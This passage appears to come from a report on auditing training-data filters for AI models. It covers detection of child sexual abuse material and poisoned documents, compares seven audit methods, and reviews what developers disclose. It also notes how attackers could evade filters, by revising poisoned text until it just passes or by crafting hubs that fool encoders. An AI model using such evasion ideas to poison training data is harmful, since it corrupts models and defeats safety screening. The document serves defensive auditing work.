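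The LAION-5B audit succeeded because it searched selectively. A random sample would have needed about 5.4 million images for a 95% chance of including one of the 3,226 suspected cases. If all of those cases were among the 3% of images tagged as unsafe, a random sample of about 163,000 tagged images would have given the same chance. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted five requests per second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would take 37 years, and checking the tagged images just over one.

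A targeted search needs a signal that separates likely poison from the rest. The unsafe score provided one for sexual images. No comparable signal exists for poison in general, and the detectors researchers have tested would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

### Methods for auditing a filter

The next table compares seven methods. Researchers have tested some on real training data, while others are proposals based on a different kind of experiment.

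| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash lists | copies of known files | new material; altered copies, if the hash is cryptographic | tested on LAION-5B |
| Neighbour counts | hubs close to many unrelated items | poison with few neighbours | tested on search collections only |
| Disagreement between two encoders | items crafted for one encoder | items that mislead both | proposal |
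| Planted test documents | how often a filter keeps a known kind of document | kinds that nobody planted | tested on quality classifiers and rebuilt pipelines |
| Manual samples near the keep threshold | wrong decisions on borderline items | poison with a very high score | proposal |
| Logs of removed data | useful data or whole groups that a filter discards | harmful data that it keeps | tested on DataComp and FineWeb |
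| Source records | suspicious websites and recent changes to pages | poison on trusted websites | tested for consent and for tracing known pages |

Planting test documents measures a filter's errors most directly, because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, mixed 35 documents containing benchmark test questions with 99,965 documents from FineWeb. It then ranked all 100,000 with four quality classifiers and concluded that DCLM's classifier would increase the share of leaked test questions in the selected data, which would inflate a model's test scores. The paper's own classifier did not noticeably favour such documents.

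A test with so few planted documents can establish only large differences. Even if a filter rejected all 35, the true pass rate for documents of that kind could be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence). An auditor would need about 300 documents, all rejected, to show that the rate is below 1%. The result would still apply only to documents like the planted ones, and an attacker who can test drafts against the filter would write a different kind.

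Comparing two encoders could expose crafted hubs. The encoders should have as little in common as possible, because the hubs that Zhang, Suya and colleagues built transferred well only between models that share part of their design. It is unclear how many ordinary items the two encoders would also disagree about, but the low agreement between public classifiers and the private one in *Beam Model Technical Report* suggests that there could be many. An auditor could also compare a picture's score with the score of its mirror image, which should reveal captions that match only the text printed in the picture.

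Reading documents just above the keep threshold makes sense if attackers revise their text only until it passes. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, all among the 10 million closest to the threshold. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would need to read about 120,000 documents sampled at random from those 10 million, compared with 12 million sampled from the whole dataset. That is still a lot of reading, and an attacker who knew about the check could aim for a higher score.

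Source records help answer questions that a document's text can't. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes an audit of CommonPool for signs that owners had refused consent, both in individual items and on the websites they came from. An auditor could also examine both documents and websites to see whether many similar documents come from one recently registered website. This would not expose comments planted on many established websites, the method Graf and colleagues studied.

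### What developers disclose

Developers published some figures on filter errors in 2025 and 2026, but few show how much harmful material a filter misses. Amazon told US Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that it had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible child sexual abuse material in 2025 and removed them before training. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Amazon found them by comparing hashes with a database of known material, and that about 99.97% of the reports came from training data Amazon did not own.

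Amazon says it deliberately sets a broad threshold, which produces "a high percentage of false positives" (Engadget, *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*), so the figure is not a count of confirmed images. Child-safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the material came from (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*, 2026). Without the source, police may be unable to find perpetrators or protect victims.

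*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the errors of a safety classifier for text, which rated 4.7% of documents as harmful. When the researchers had 975 documents with a "severe" rating relabelled, only 2.7% were labelled severe again and 61% were labelled benign. Common false positives included source code, domain-registration records and chemical safety data sheets. The researchers checked only documents that the classifier had rated as harmful, so they couldn't measure how many harmful documents it had missed.

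A summary score can also hide the miss rate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.941 for a classifier that judges whole documents. A classifier would get that score if it missed 11% of the documents it should remove and flagged none wrongly, or if it missed none but 11% of the documents it flagged were wrong. Someone worried about poison or dangerous knowledge would need to know which case is closer to the truth. The paper also reports an 11% error rate for its best token classifier, measured against software-generated labels.

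In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has sections on the classifier's precision in use, its performance across demographic groups and its known limitations. Other developers could adopt this format for the filters they apply to training data.

A developer can follow the EU's disclosure template and US data security guidance without measuring how much harmful material its filter keeps. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, developers describe in general terms how they avoid or remove illegal content, but they need not report error rates or tests with planted documents. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance on AI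 data security that recommends recording where data came from, verifying files with hashes and looking for signs of poisoning. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum miss rate.
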